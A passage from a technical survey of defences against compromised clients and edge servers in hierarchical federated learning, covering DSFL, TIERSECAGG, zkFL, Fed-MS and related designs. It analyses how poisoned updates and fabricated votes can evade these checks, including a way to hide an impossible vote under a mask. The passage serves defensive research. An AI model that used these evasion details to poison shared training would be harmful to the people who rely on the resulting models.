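Gouge's simulation can move any client to any cohort, but a real cloud server can't regroup phones this freely because a phone can't connect to a base station across the city. If the same ten clients always use one edge server and all take part in every round, they all get the same score, however long training lasts.

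With five malicious clients placed at random among ten fixed edge servers, about 4.2 servers are contaminated on average. Excluding every client with a high score would remove about 42 clients, 37 of them honest. The cloud server also couldn't determine whether the fault lay with a client or the edge server itself.

Tracing can still work if only some clients take part in each round. Suppose an edge server has one malicious client among ten and picks three at random each round. On average, an honest client shares only 2/9 (22%) of its rounds with the malicious one. Over many rounds, the cloud could identify the malicious client by comparing who took part with which aggregates were flagged, provided that the edge server reports participation honestly. Cars and other moving devices would also change groups as they move between edge servers.

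But this mixing is a privacy risk even when every round uses secure aggregation. In *Securing Secure Aggregation*, Güler and colleagues (2021) showed that a server that picks clients at random can eventually reconstruct their individual models by comparing aggregates from different rounds. This takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of clients, assuming the models barely change between rounds, as happens near convergence.

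Preventing this permanently requires clients to belong to fixed batches whose members always take part together or not at all, as So and colleagues proved. Tracing can't distinguish the members of a batch because their participation records are identical. Small batches are a possible compromise. In tests with 120 clients and 12 places per round, batches of three or four allowed almost as many clients to take part as random selection did, with similar accuracy. Tracing could then narrow the suspects only to a batch of three or four clients.

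### Splitting each update between two servers

Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues (2025), in *DSFL*, combine privacy with filtering by using two servers that must not share what they receive. Each round works as follows:

1. Each client sends its model plus random noise to one server, and its model minus the same noise to the other. The average of the two is the true model.
2. One server assigns the clients to overlapping random groups and sends the other server its total for each group. The second server can then calculate each group's average model, but not an individual client's model.
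3. The second server measures each group's squared distance from the average of all clients. A client's score is the sum of the distances of its groups.
4. The servers keep the clients whose scores are closest to the median score. With ten clients and an expected two attackers, they keep eight.
5. Every client pays a fixed number of credits to take part. It earns credits if the servers keep its update and loses more if they don't, and a client that runs out can no longer take part.

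The credits carry evidence from one round to the next, much like Gouge's scores. But they are flawed because they add up distances instead of averaging them. In the published example, each client belongs to one to three small groups. If all the groups were equally far from the average, a client in three groups would score three times as high as a client in one, so an honest client could look unusual only because of its group assignments. Dividing each client's score by the number of groups it belongs to would fix this.

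Herath and colleagues tested DSFL with 20% of clients flipping labels and reversing their updates. The table shows percent accuracy on non-IID data. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes. DSFL builds on LSFL, an earlier two-server system.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 55.2 | 28.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 60.9 | 50.4 |
| Median | 76.6 | 57.0 |
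| LSFL | 95.3 | 59.6 |
| DSFL | 95.1 | 61.2 |

DSFL was about as accurate as LSFL, and its main advantage is privacy. In LSFL, a single client that colludes with one of the servers can help that server recover every other client's model. DSFL prevents this by comparing groups instead of individual clients.

The advantage over plain averaging is harder to judge. On IID CIFAR-100, DSFL reached 68.0% with 30% of clients malicious, while plain averaging reached 55.2% with no attackers. Filtering out attackers can't explain a better result than training without them, so something else about the training probably differed.

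DSFL takes much less time and traffic than encryption. With ten clients, a DSFL round took 56 milliseconds and about 1.1 MB of traffic, compared with 22 milliseconds and 0.5 MB for plain averaging, and about a second and 13 MB for a method that calculates with encrypted models.

DSFL can also group clients from different places, because its groups exist only in the servers' calculations. However, both servers need a model-sized share from every client, so if the cloud server is one of them, the hierarchy no longer reduces traffic to the cloud. The design also relies on both servers to follow the protocol. If they pool their shares, they can read every client's model.

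## Can a compromised edge server be caught by cryptographic checks?

Cryptographic checks can catch an edge server that sends contradictory reports or computes its sum incorrectly, but they can't show that the updates in a correct sum were harmless. Checks that need less computation catch less. TIERSECAGG, which Joo and colleagues designed for hierarchies with untrustworthy edge servers, detects contradictory reports but accepts an invented one if it has the right form. Other systems make a server prove that its arithmetic is correct, which can take most of an hour per round for a large network.

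### What would a check have to show?

An edge aggregate is sound only if the edge server reported one consistent value, it computed that value correctly from its clients' updates, and those updates were benign. In the earlier example, clients A and B sent 6 and 18, so edge server 1 should have reported their weighted average, 15. The table shows how each condition can fail.

| What happens | Consistent report? | Correct computation? | Benign inputs? |
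|---|---|---|---|
| The edge server reports 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It reports 15 to one server and 40 to another | No | No | Yes |
| It reports 40 to everyone | Yes | No | Yes |
| A sends 66 instead of 6, and the edge server reports 30 | Yes | Yes | No |

Secret sharing among edge servers can show that a report is consistent. Showing that the computation was correct requires a proof that ties the result to the clients' signed updates. No cryptographic check can show that the inputs are benign, though some can limit an update's size or confirm which device produced the data.

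### How does TIERSECAGG count votes?

TIERSECAGG is the sign-voting system discussed earlier in the context of attackers' influence. Each edge server reports its clients' majority vote, +1 or −1, on every parameter, and the sign of the weighted total of these votes determines which way the parameter moves. With ten edge servers, each with weight 3, the total lies between −30 and 30.

The edge servers hide their votes from the cloud server, which learns only the total. This protects privacy, but it also means that the cloud server can't look for suspicious votes. The edge servers therefore check one another, in four steps:

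1. **Masking.** Each edge server hides its weighted vote with pairwise random masks that cancel in the total, as in secure aggregation.
2. **Secret sharing.** Each edge server draws a random curve whose value at zero is its masked vote, and sends every edge server one point on the curve. The curve is a polynomial of degree t, where t is the number of malicious edge servers the system should tolerate. Any t points reveal nothing about the masked vote, but t + 1 points fix the whole curve.
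3. **Consistency check.** The cloud server then publishes a random number χ. Each edge server multiplies the point it received from edge server 1 by χ, the point from edge server 2 by χ², and so on, and announces the sum. If the sums don't lie on a polynomial of degree t, the cloud server aborts the round.
4. **Recovery.** The edge servers forward their points to the cloud server, which reconstructs each masked vote and adds them up. Error correction lets it cope with some false or missing points.

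### A report in numbers

Suppose there are five edge servers and t = 1, so each curve is a straight line. Edge server 1 has a masked vote of 10 and picks a slope of 4. It sends out the points 14, 18, 22, 26 and 30, and anyone who extends the line back to zero gets 10.

If edge server 4 forwards 5 instead of 26, the other four points still lie on one line, so the cloud server can ignore the 5 and recover 10. With two false points, the cloud server might not be able to identify the true line, because a second line could pass through both false points and one true point. Each line would then fit three of the five points.

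Now suppose edge server 2 sends out 5, 7, 9, 11 and 20, although the last point should be 13. With χ = 2, and counting only these two servers' points, the sums are 48, 64, 80, 96 and 140. The first four rise in steps of 16 and the last one jumps by 44, so the check fails. (The real protocol does this arithmetic with numbers that wrap around, which changes nothing important here.)

Two colluding edge servers could make their errors cancel if they knew χ in advance, so the cloud server publishes it only after every point has gone out. The errors could still cancel by chance, with probability at most the number of edge servers times the number of parameters, divided by the number of possible values of χ. For ten edge servers and a model with 37,254 parameters, a 59-bit χ keeps this probability below one in a trillion. A single check covers all the parameters, so the check adds almost no traffic.

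### Why fewer than a quarter?

With Q edge servers, the cloud server can recover a masked vote despite e false points and s missing ones if

2e + s ≤ Q − t − 1

Correcting a false point takes twice as many extra points as making up for a missing one, because the cloud server also has to locate the false point. Joo and colleagues allow for t false points and t honest servers that drop out in the same round. This requires 3t ≤ Q − t − 1, so t must be less than Q/4. A system with four or fewer edge servers can't correct for any malicious ones. Five to eight servers can correct for one, and nine to twelve can correct for two.

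The points also add a lot of traffic, because every edge server sends one point per parameter to every other edge server. With ten edge servers and 37,254 parameters, a round takes 5.31 MB of traffic above the client level, compared with about 1.5 MB for ten uncompressed models of that size.

### What kinds of misconduct does it cover?

Joo and colleagues sort an edge server's possible misconduct into four types.

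| Misconduct | What the edge server does | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Sends out points that don't lie on one valid curve | The check fails and the cloud server aborts the round |
| Channel splitting | Tries to tell the cloud server one thing and the other edge servers another | It has no way to do this, because the cloud server gets its report only through the shared points |
| Late repudiation | Denies a report after making it | The honest edge servers' points reconstruct the report |
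| Semantic fabrication | Puts an invented vote on a valid curve | Nothing detects it |

The evidence against late repudiation is weaker than a digital signature, because an outsider would have to trust the edge servers that supplied the points.

The most serious gap is semantic fabrication, in which a compromised edge server ignores its clients, makes up a vote for every parameter and shares it correctly. Joo and colleagues limit the damage from false votes rather than detect them. Since a false vote shifts the total by at most twice the server's weight, two malicious edge servers of weight 3 can shift it by at most 2 × 2 × 3 = 12.

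This can't reverse an 8–2 vote among the ten edge servers, because the total falls only from 18 to 6. But it can turn a 7–3 vote into a tie and reverse a 6–4 vote. Close votes may be common late in training, when honest gradients are small and noisy. If the honest edge servers voted at random and ties counted as +1, two compromised servers that always voted −1 would raise the chance of a −1 result from 38% to 64%. They could choose the direction separately for each parameter and repeat this every round, which might be enough to plant a backdoor.

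The limit of 12 also requires the number under each mask to be a valid vote (+3 or −3 in this example), which the published protocol doesn't enforce. A compromised edge server could put −27 there instead of 3. The points would still lie on a valid curve, so the check would pass, and the mask would hide the impossible number from the cloud server. A single edge server could therefore change the total of a 9–1 vote from 24 to −6, reversing the result.

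A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a hidden number meets some condition without revealing the number, could close this gap. But Joo and colleagues designed TIERSECAGG to work without such proofs, and they leave detecting invented votes to future work.

### What does it cost to abort?

Joo and colleagues tested these attacks on UCI HAR, a set of motion-sensor recordings of six everyday activities. The system had ten edge servers with three clients each, so it could tolerate two malicious servers. Without an attack, accuracy after 200 rounds was 91.63%. The table gives the percentage accuracy under attack, averaged over three runs.

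| Attack | 1 malicious edge server | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent points, with protection | 91.63 | 91.63 | 18.90 |
| Inconsistent points, without protection | 93.58 | 92.25 | 90.06 |
| Reversed votes | 93.58 | 92.25 | 90.06 |
| Random votes | 92.82 | 93.37 | 93.25 |

With three inconsistent edge servers, the protected system aborted every round, so the model learned nothing and its accuracy was about the same as guessing among six classes. The unprotected system lost less than two points of accuracy, so in this test the protection reduced accuracy far more than the attack did.

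The simulation treats an undetected inconsistent report as a reversed vote, so the unprotected results are identical to those for reversed votes. Several attacked runs did better than the clean one, which suggests that differences of about two points are due to chance. The attacks were weak, and none tried to plant a backdoor or share an impossible vote.

Joo and colleagues describe the collapse as an intended fail-safe. Aborting makes sense when one bad round could do lasting harm, but an attack that starts in the first round leaves the model untrained. One that starts late leaves the last good model in use and only stops it from improving. In either case, an attacker who only wants to halt training doesn't need a carefully designed poisoned update.

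The published algorithm is even easier to halt than the results suggest, because it aborts whenever the check fails. A single edge server can make the check fail by sending out inconsistent points or announcing a wrong sum. The simulation assumed that the cloud server recovers as long as no more than two edge servers misbehave, so the two results of 91.63% show what successful recovery would achieve, not how the basic algorithm would perform.

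### Can the cloud server exclude the culprit?

Joo and colleagues propose a procedure for this, but the tests didn't include it. When the joint check fails, the cloud server tries to reconstruct each edge server's curve separately. An honest server's curve can always be reconstructed despite t false points and t missing ones, so if reconstruction fails, that edge server must be at fault. The cloud server drops its report and marks it for removal, so an edge server that persistently equivocates would disrupt training only once.

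The extra work is manageable. With six edge servers, the cloud server's computing time on UCI HAR rises from about 20 to 181 milliseconds in a round with faults. For a network about 12 times as large, it rises from 0.28 to 2.4 seconds.

The published description, however, doesn't explain how to recover the total after dropping a report. This also removes that server's masks, so the masks in the other reports no longer cancel and the total becomes meaningless. The simplest fix would be to repeat the round with new masks and without the excluded server. Exclusion also cuts off that server's honest clients unless they can reach another edge server. It doesn't stop an edge server that invents votes but shares them correctly, because the cloud server can still reconstruct those curves.

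### Can an edge server prove its arithmetic?

To rule out invented reports, a server has to show that its result comes from what its clients actually sent. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *zkFL*, designed a proof of this for federated learning with one server. It relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes: a commitment hides a value but prevents anyone from changing it later. A client commits to its update w by computing

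C = gʷ hˢ

where g and h are public and s is a random number. Multiplying two commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. If two clients commit to 6 and 18, the product is a commitment to 24.

Each round of zkFL works as follows:

1. Every client sends the server its update, its random number and a signed commitment.
2. The server adds up the updates and multiplies the commitments.
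3. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the commitments match the updates, that the result is their sum and that the signatures are genuine.
4. The clients check the proof before they train on the new model.

A server that drops, replaces or invents an update can't produce a valid proof if everyone agrees on who took part. Otherwise, it could leave a client off the list and correctly prove the sum of the rest. In a hierarchy, the cloud server could register the clients' keys and keep this list itself.

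The proof doesn't change training, so accuracy stays the same, but it is slow. For ResNet18, an image network with 11 million parameters, a client needed 10 to 20 minutes to compute its commitments. For ResNet50, which has about twice as many parameters, the server needed about 55 minutes to produce the proof, and checking it took roughly half as long. Traffic about tripled, to 1.5 GB. Wang, Dong and colleagues also describe a version in which the computers that maintain a blockchain check the proof for the clients. The clients must then wait for the blockchain to finalise the result, about 15 minutes on Ethereum or an hour on Bitcoin.

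This overhead would multiply in a hierarchy. An edge server would need a new proof in every edge round, because a poisoned edge model can corrupt its honest clients' training before the next cloud round. With ten edge rounds per cloud round, an edge server would take about nine hours to produce the proofs for ResNet50. The cloud server would also need the clients' commitments to check a proof, which would undo much of the reduction in traffic.

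*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) points out that zkFL proves only unweighted sums, whereas edge servers usually weight clients by their amount of data. It proposes proofs of 10 to 100 KB that cover weighted averages, missing clients and filtering. Even with these proofs, a client could report a false data count and the server could correctly apply it.

A check that takes less computation may be enough for a plain sum. In *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators*, Bottoni, Zizzo and Braghino (2025) have clients attach tags to their updates. The tags combine along with the updates, so the clients can check the total against the combined tags. The method works with secure aggregation and adds little computation.

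*RaSA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is designed specifically for hierarchies with malicious edge servers. Its verification method detects the servers' misbehaviour, and it reweights clients' gradients to cope with non-IID data. It also sends redundant data so that slow links and dropouts don't hold up training. It decodes this data 1.33 and 6.4 times as fast as two earlier kinds of scheme, but these figures don't measure the overhead of catching a dishonest edge server.

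The table compares the main designs, including two that also filter or reweight clients. A dash means the published summary gives no figure for the overhead of checking.

| Design | What the check shows | Cost | Built for edge servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIERSECAGG, Joo and colleagues | Each edge server made one consistent report | 5.31 MB per round above the clients, for 37,254 parameters | Yes |
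| RaSA, Wang, Huang and colleagues | Whether an edge server misbehaved | – | Yes |
| zkFL, Wang, Dong and colleagues | The result is the sum of the clients' signed updates | About 55 minutes to prove, for 23.5 million parameters | No |
| Another system called zkFL, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *zkFL* | The server aggregated correctly; it also reweights suspect clients | – | No |
| Verifiable filtering, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* | The server filtered and averaged the updates correctly | Minutes of computing and hundreds of megabytes | No |

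### Why doesn't a correct proof exclude poisoned clients?

A proof of aggregation shows what the server did with the updates but doesn't check how the clients produced them. If client A sends 66 instead of 6, it can commit to 66 and sign it like any other update. Edge server 1 can then correctly prove that the weighted average is 30. Wang, Dong and colleagues consider only a malicious server, so their design doesn't cover this case.

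TIERSECAGG has the same limit. Its clients also use secret sharing to hide their votes from the edge server, and its protection against "Byzantine" clients only corrects false or missing pieces of these votes. A client that trains on poisoned data and shares the resulting vote correctly counts as a normal voter. In a test with six clients per edge server, accuracy stayed at 92.33% when one client in each group sent false pieces and another dropped out, but fell to 40.13% when three sent false pieces.

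*PRoVeFL* lists three systems that do check clients' inputs: ELSA, ACORN and EIFFeL. They enforce limits on hidden updates within secure aggregation, much as Sun and colleagues suggested. These limits would stop a heavily boosted update, but not a poisoned one of ordinary length.

Another approach is to check where the data came from. Lee, Heiss and colleagues (2024) observe in *End-to-End Verifiable Decentralized Federated Learning* that proofs of training and aggregation don't help if someone corrupts the data beforehand, so their system also proves that the data came from a certified device. This makes it harder to alter a traffic camera's recordings, but an attacker could still put a misleading sign in front of the camera.

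A server can also prove that it ran a filter. In the system by Lesaignoux and colleagues, the server compares the direction of each client's update with that of the sum of all updates. It drops updates whose cosine similarity to the sum is below a fixed threshold and averages the rest. It then proves every step without publicly revealing which clients it dropped. An edge server that had to provide such a proof couldn't skip the filter unnoticed. However, the server has to see the clients' updates, and Lesaignoux and colleagues leave systems with several aggregators to future work.

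The filter is deliberately simple because medians and Krum need sorting or many comparisons, which take a lot of computation to prove. It still worked well. Across three datasets and six attacks, accuracy averaged 2.7 points below its level without an attack, compared with 2.8 for the median and 1.8 for an earlier filter by the same team that is too complex to prove efficiently.

The filter's weakest results were against Min-Sum, the attack that keeps a malicious update close to the honest ones. On handwritten characters from 30 clients, 40% of them malicious, it classified only about 81% of the clients correctly, which means about six mistakes. The proof would still be valid, because it shows only that the server applied the threshold as agreed.

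## Does connecting clients to several edge servers help?

Connecting a client to several edge servers can protect it from a compromised one if the client receives models from at least three servers, most of them are honest, and the client filters the models instead of averaging them. The aim is to keep any single edge server from controlling what the client receives or what the cloud server receives from the client. But the extra connections add traffic and can give malicious clients more influence.

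### Why does a client need three servers?

Suppose the model is a single number and a client receives 1.0, 1.1 and 9.0 from three edge servers. The mean is 3.7 and the median is 1.1. If the third server is compromised, the median will stay between 1.0 and 1.1 whatever number that server sends.

With only two servers, the client might receive 1.0 and 9.0. It can detect that something is wrong, but it can't determine which value is correct. The median of two numbers is just their mean, 5.0, so it gives no protection. The client could pick the number closer to its previous model, but then a compromised server could send small changes that always look plausible.

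The median also works less well when honest servers disagree. If two honest servers in different areas send 1.0 and 8.0, a compromised third server can put the median anywhere in between.

### How does Fed-MS work?

Fed-MS, the design by Qi and colleagues, applies this idea to federated learning with several edge servers and no cloud server. Each round has four steps:

1. Each client trains on its own data and uploads its model to one edge server, chosen at random.
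2. Each edge server averages the models it receives.
3. Every edge server sends its average to all the clients.
4. Each client takes the trimmed mean of these models, dropping the B highest and B lowest values of each parameter, where B is the number of compromised servers. The result is its starting point for the next round.

With ten servers and B = 2, a client drops four of the ten values and averages the other six.

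A client uploads to only one server per round, but its uploads reach different servers over time. If two of the ten servers are compromised and ignore what they receive, about a fifth of the clients' updates are lost each round, but the affected clients vary. Choosing servers at random also gives each server a mix of clients with different data, so the honest servers' averages tend to be similar and the filter works better.

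### How many bad servers can it tolerate?

Qi and colleagues state the condition as B ≤ P/2, where P is the number of edge servers. Their proof requires B to be strictly less than P/2, because the client would drop every value if B were exactly P/2. The client also has to know B or an upper limit on it.

The error that filtering adds is proportional to 4P / (P − 2B)², where P is the number of servers and B is the number compromised. With ten servers, this factor is 0.4 when none are compromised, 1.1 when two are and 10 when four are, so the guarantee weakens quickly as B approaches half of P.

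Qi and colleagues conclude that the gap between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of training rounds. They assume smooth, strongly convex losses, which neural networks don't have.

The proof also seems to have a gap. It adds the squared filtering error to the squared distance from the best model, which is valid on average only if the errors don't tend to point in a particular direction. Compromised servers can push the model in the same direction every round. If the model is 3 away from the best value and the filtering error moves it 1 further away, the squared distance is 16, not 9 + 1 = 10. A lower learning rate shrinks the push, but it also shrinks the correction from honest training, so the model could settle at a fixed distance from the best one. The 1/T result therefore doesn't clearly hold against a persistent attacker.

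### What did the Fed-MS experiments find?

Qi and colleagues simulated 50 honest clients and ten edge servers, and trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. With two of the servers compromised, Fed-MS reached 73–76% accuracy under four attacks, about the same as without an attack. The attacks were added noise, random parameters, partly reversed updates and out-of-date models.

Under the noise attack, Fed-MS kept accuracy at about 75% with up to three compromised servers. Without a filter, accuracy fell to 48% with one compromised server and 25% with three. The tests didn't include four compromised servers, the most that the proof allows.

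When B was underestimated, so that clients dropped only one value from each end although two servers were compromised, accuracy stayed below 20% under the random-parameter and partly-reversed-update attacks.

The second of these results is hard to explain. According to the published formula, a compromised server undoes 60% of the latest change in its model. If two of ten servers did this, a plain average would lose only 12% of a round's progress, which shouldn't ruin training. The code may have used a stronger attack than the formula describes.

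Fed-MS doesn't defend against malicious clients, a problem Qi and colleagues leave to future work. Its edge servers take plain averages, so even if every server were honest, five malicious clients out of 50 would contaminate about four of the ten averages in a typical round.

### Can a client download fewer models?

Qi and colleagues describe their work as the first on federated learning with Byzantine servers, but researchers had already studied the problem in distributed machine learning. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Guirguis, 2019) presents LiuBei, a system in which each worker usually downloads only one model per round.

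The worker runs two checks on that model. The first compares how sharply the worker's gradient changes against how sharply it changed before. The second checks that the model isn't too far from the worker's prediction, which it makes by applying its latest gradient to its old model. If either check fails, the worker tries another server. The servers occasionally exchange models so that the honest servers' models don't drift apart.

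LiuBei needs more than 3f servers to tolerate f Byzantine ones. Taking a median works with fewer, more than 2f, but each worker must download a model from every server in every round. To tolerate one Byzantine server, a worker taking a median downloads three models from three servers, while a worker using LiuBei usually downloads one, and at most two, from a group of four.

LiuBei lost about 5% in accuracy and took about 24% longer to converge than ordinary training. It assumes workers have IID data. A client with unusual data would predict the next global model poorly, so the second check might reject honest servers or need a looser limit.

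### Why isn't it enough to average the models?

In the 2026 hybrid hierarchical design by Liu and colleagues, clients in overlapping coverage areas also receive models from several edge servers, but they take a plain average of those models. In the earlier example, such a client would start training from 3.7. If the compromised server sent 1,000 instead of 9.0, the client would start from 334.

Averaging can even help poison spread. The client trains from the poisoned average and uploads the result to all its edge servers, so the honest ones receive some of the poison before the next cloud round. In a basic hierarchy, the compromised server's poison couldn't reach the honest servers until that round.

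Liu and colleagues connected clients to several edge servers to speed up training, not to resist attacks. When each edge server's data came mostly from two of ten classes, training converged up to twice as fast. Only 15 of the 57 clients could reach more than one edge server, so even with a median, the other 42 would have had no second edge model to compare.

### Could the cloud compare reports in the same way?

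The cloud server could detect a poisoned aggregate if several edge servers aggregated the same clients. Suppose clients A and B send updates of 6 and 18 to three edge servers, and B has three times A's weight. The two honest servers report the weighted average, 15. If the third reports 40, the cloud server can reject it without knowing anything about the clients' data.

This would avoid having to tell a poisoned edge aggregate from an honest one with unusual data, because honest servers with the same inputs should compute exactly the same aggregate. Like the proofs in the previous section, it wouldn't catch a poisoned update that every server averaged correctly. A malicious client could also send each server a different update to make honest servers disagree, so the servers would first need to check that they had received the same one.

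State machine replication is a standard way to keep copies of a server in agreement. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoided it because it takes several rounds of messages per training step, which is a lot of communication when models are large. Edge servers can instead run the consistency checks from the previous section, but those don't show that a report matches the clients' updates.

### Can honest participants learn inside a corrupted group?

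Connecting clients to several edge servers can help in a simpler kind of learning. *Byzantine-resilient Collaborative Hierarchical Non-Bayesian Learning*, by Mclaughlin, Ding and colleagues, studies agents that try to work out which of several hypotheses is true. For example, sensors might try to identify which of three faults a machine has. The paper's theorem does not cover training neural networks.

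The agents belong to separate sub-networks, and up to F agents in the whole system are Byzantine. A sub-network is sound if information still spreads among its honest agents after they discard extreme messages, and the agents whose information spreads can together distinguish the hypotheses. A sound sub-network must have more than 3F agents.

For each pair of hypotheses, every agent keeps a score for how strongly the evidence favours one over the other. The scores change as follows:

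1. Each agent in a sound sub-network discards the F highest and F lowest scores it hears from its neighbours, averages the rest with its own, and adds its latest evidence.
2. Every few rounds, a trusted central server asks a randomly chosen agent from each sub-network for its score. If there are fewer than 2F + 1 sub-networks, it asks extra agents.
3. The server discards the F highest and F lowest answers and averages the rest.
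4. It sends the result to the chosen agents in the unsound sub-networks, which replace their own scores with it.

Mclaughlin and colleagues proved that if at least F + 1 sub-networks are sound, every honest agent eventually identifies the true hypothesis, even in a sub-network where most agents are Byzantine.

Suppose F = 2 and there are five sub-networks, three of them sound. The fourth has three agents, two of them Byzantine. Agents from the sound sub-networks report scores of 50, 55 and 60 in favour of the truth, an agent from the fifth, which has no evidence, reports 0, and a Byzantine agent from the fourth reports −1,000. The server discards the two highest and two lowest scores, which leaves 50. Eventually, the server picks the honest agent in the fourth sub-network and sends it a similar score.

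This result doesn't carry over easily to hierarchical federated learning. The scores can tolerate a limited amount of false evidence because true evidence keeps accumulating, but a small persistent error in a neural network's parameters can do lasting harm. The algorithm also requires information about which sub-networks are sound. And its central server contacts agents directly, while in a client-edge-cloud hierarchy a compromised edge server sits between the cloud server and the clients.

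### Does it help to pick the edge server at random?

*TrustHFL* (Sisi Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides edge servers into groups and, in each round, randomly picks one server from each group to aggregate the clients' models. A blockchain, a shared record that no single server can rewrite, stores a hash of each client's model and controls which servers may request it. The chosen server then shares copies of the clients' models with the rest of its group.

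Random selection makes it harder for an attacker to predict which server to attack, but it doesn't limit what a compromised server can do once it is picked. If one of five servers in a group is compromised, it has an 89% chance of being picked at least once in ten rounds, and one boosted aggregate may be enough to plant a backdoor.

The hashes don't show whether the edge server averaged the models correctly. The other servers in the group could check this by recomputing the average from their copies, but the published design doesn't include that step.

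The experiments measured accuracy, training time and the blockchain's speed but didn't test malicious edge servers, so TrustHFL's protection against them remains unproven. Sisi Zhou and colleagues leave defences against poisoning to future work. Removing the blockchain cut the time per training epoch by about 5–9% and left accuracy almost unchanged, so the record-keeping adds fairly little overhead.

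Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026) address malicious clients and edge servers together in *Blockchain-Assisted Privacy-Preserving and Robust Federated Learning in Edge Computing*. Clients upload encrypted updates, and a two-layer defence combines cosine similarity with truth discovery, which estimates how reliable each source is while combining their reports. The researchers report that this defence resists targeted and untargeted poisoning on both IID and non-IID data.

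### How much influence do malicious clients gain?

Alqattan and colleagues found that backdoors were stronger when malicious clients were in overlapping coverage areas. Liu and colleagues prevent double counting by dividing a client's weight equally among its edge servers.

A client that uploads to several edge servers can contaminate all of their aggregates, even if its weight is divided among them. The earlier example had nine edge servers, with plain averages at the edge and a median at the cloud, and an attacker needed five malicious clients to break the median. If each client can upload to three servers, two malicious clients are enough, because they can contaminate six of the nine aggregates.

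Some systems deliberately give more weight to clients that reach several edge servers. *Robustness Against Untargeted Attacks of Multi-Server Federated Learning for Image Classification* (Mladenovic, 2024), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested one such system, FedMes, with three edge servers and 20 clients. A client that reaches all three servers gets three times the normal weight at each, so its total influence is nine times that of a client that reaches only one.

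Two malicious clients used the Min-Max attack, which keeps poisoned updates close to honest ones. One could reach two servers and the other all three. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last column gives the best result among six defences that Mladenovic adapted from single-server systems.

| Dataset and network | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, best defence |
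|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 50.9 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 52.6 | 15.1 | 19.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, AlexNet | 82.6 | 23.5 | 40.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, VGG11 | 81.9 | 16.0 | 25.5 |

None of the defences came close to restoring normal accuracy, even though the data were IID. But the extra weight may not be the main cause, since replacing the client that could reach all three servers with one that could reach only a single server clearly weakened the attack in just one of the four cases.

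The trimmed mean may also have removed too few values. It dropped one value from each end for every two attackers expected. Both attackers sent the same update, so one copy could survive. Mladenovic didn't test filtering by the clients, which averaged the models they received.

### What do the extra connections cost?

The table counts model transfers per round for 50 clients, assuming that each transfer goes to one recipient.

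| Arrangement | Uploads | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 50 | 50 |
| Three servers per client, both ways | 150 | 150 |
| Fed-MS with ten servers | 50 | 500 |
| Ten servers per client, both ways | 500 | 500 |

Fed-MS adds traffic only to downloads, which suits phones because they usually download faster than they upload. Radio can also reduce the number of transmissions, because an edge server can broadcast one model to all its clients and, in the design by Liu and colleagues, several edge servers can receive the same upload. Each client still has to receive and store several models.

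Limited coverage is harder to fix. Fed-MS assumes that every client can reach every edge server, but a phone may be in range of only one or two suitable base stations. A client is protected only if most of the servers it can reach are honest. Even if only two of ten edge servers are compromised, a client that can reach just three servers is unprotected if two of them are the compromised ones.

Suppose each edge server has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others.

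| Edge servers in reach | Chance that honest servers aren't a majority |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 3 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 0.9% |

Connecting a client to a second edge server lets it notice when the servers disagree, but makes an honest majority less likely. Adding a third server makes the biggest difference. These figures are too optimistic if the servers share an operator or software, because one attack could then compromise all of them.
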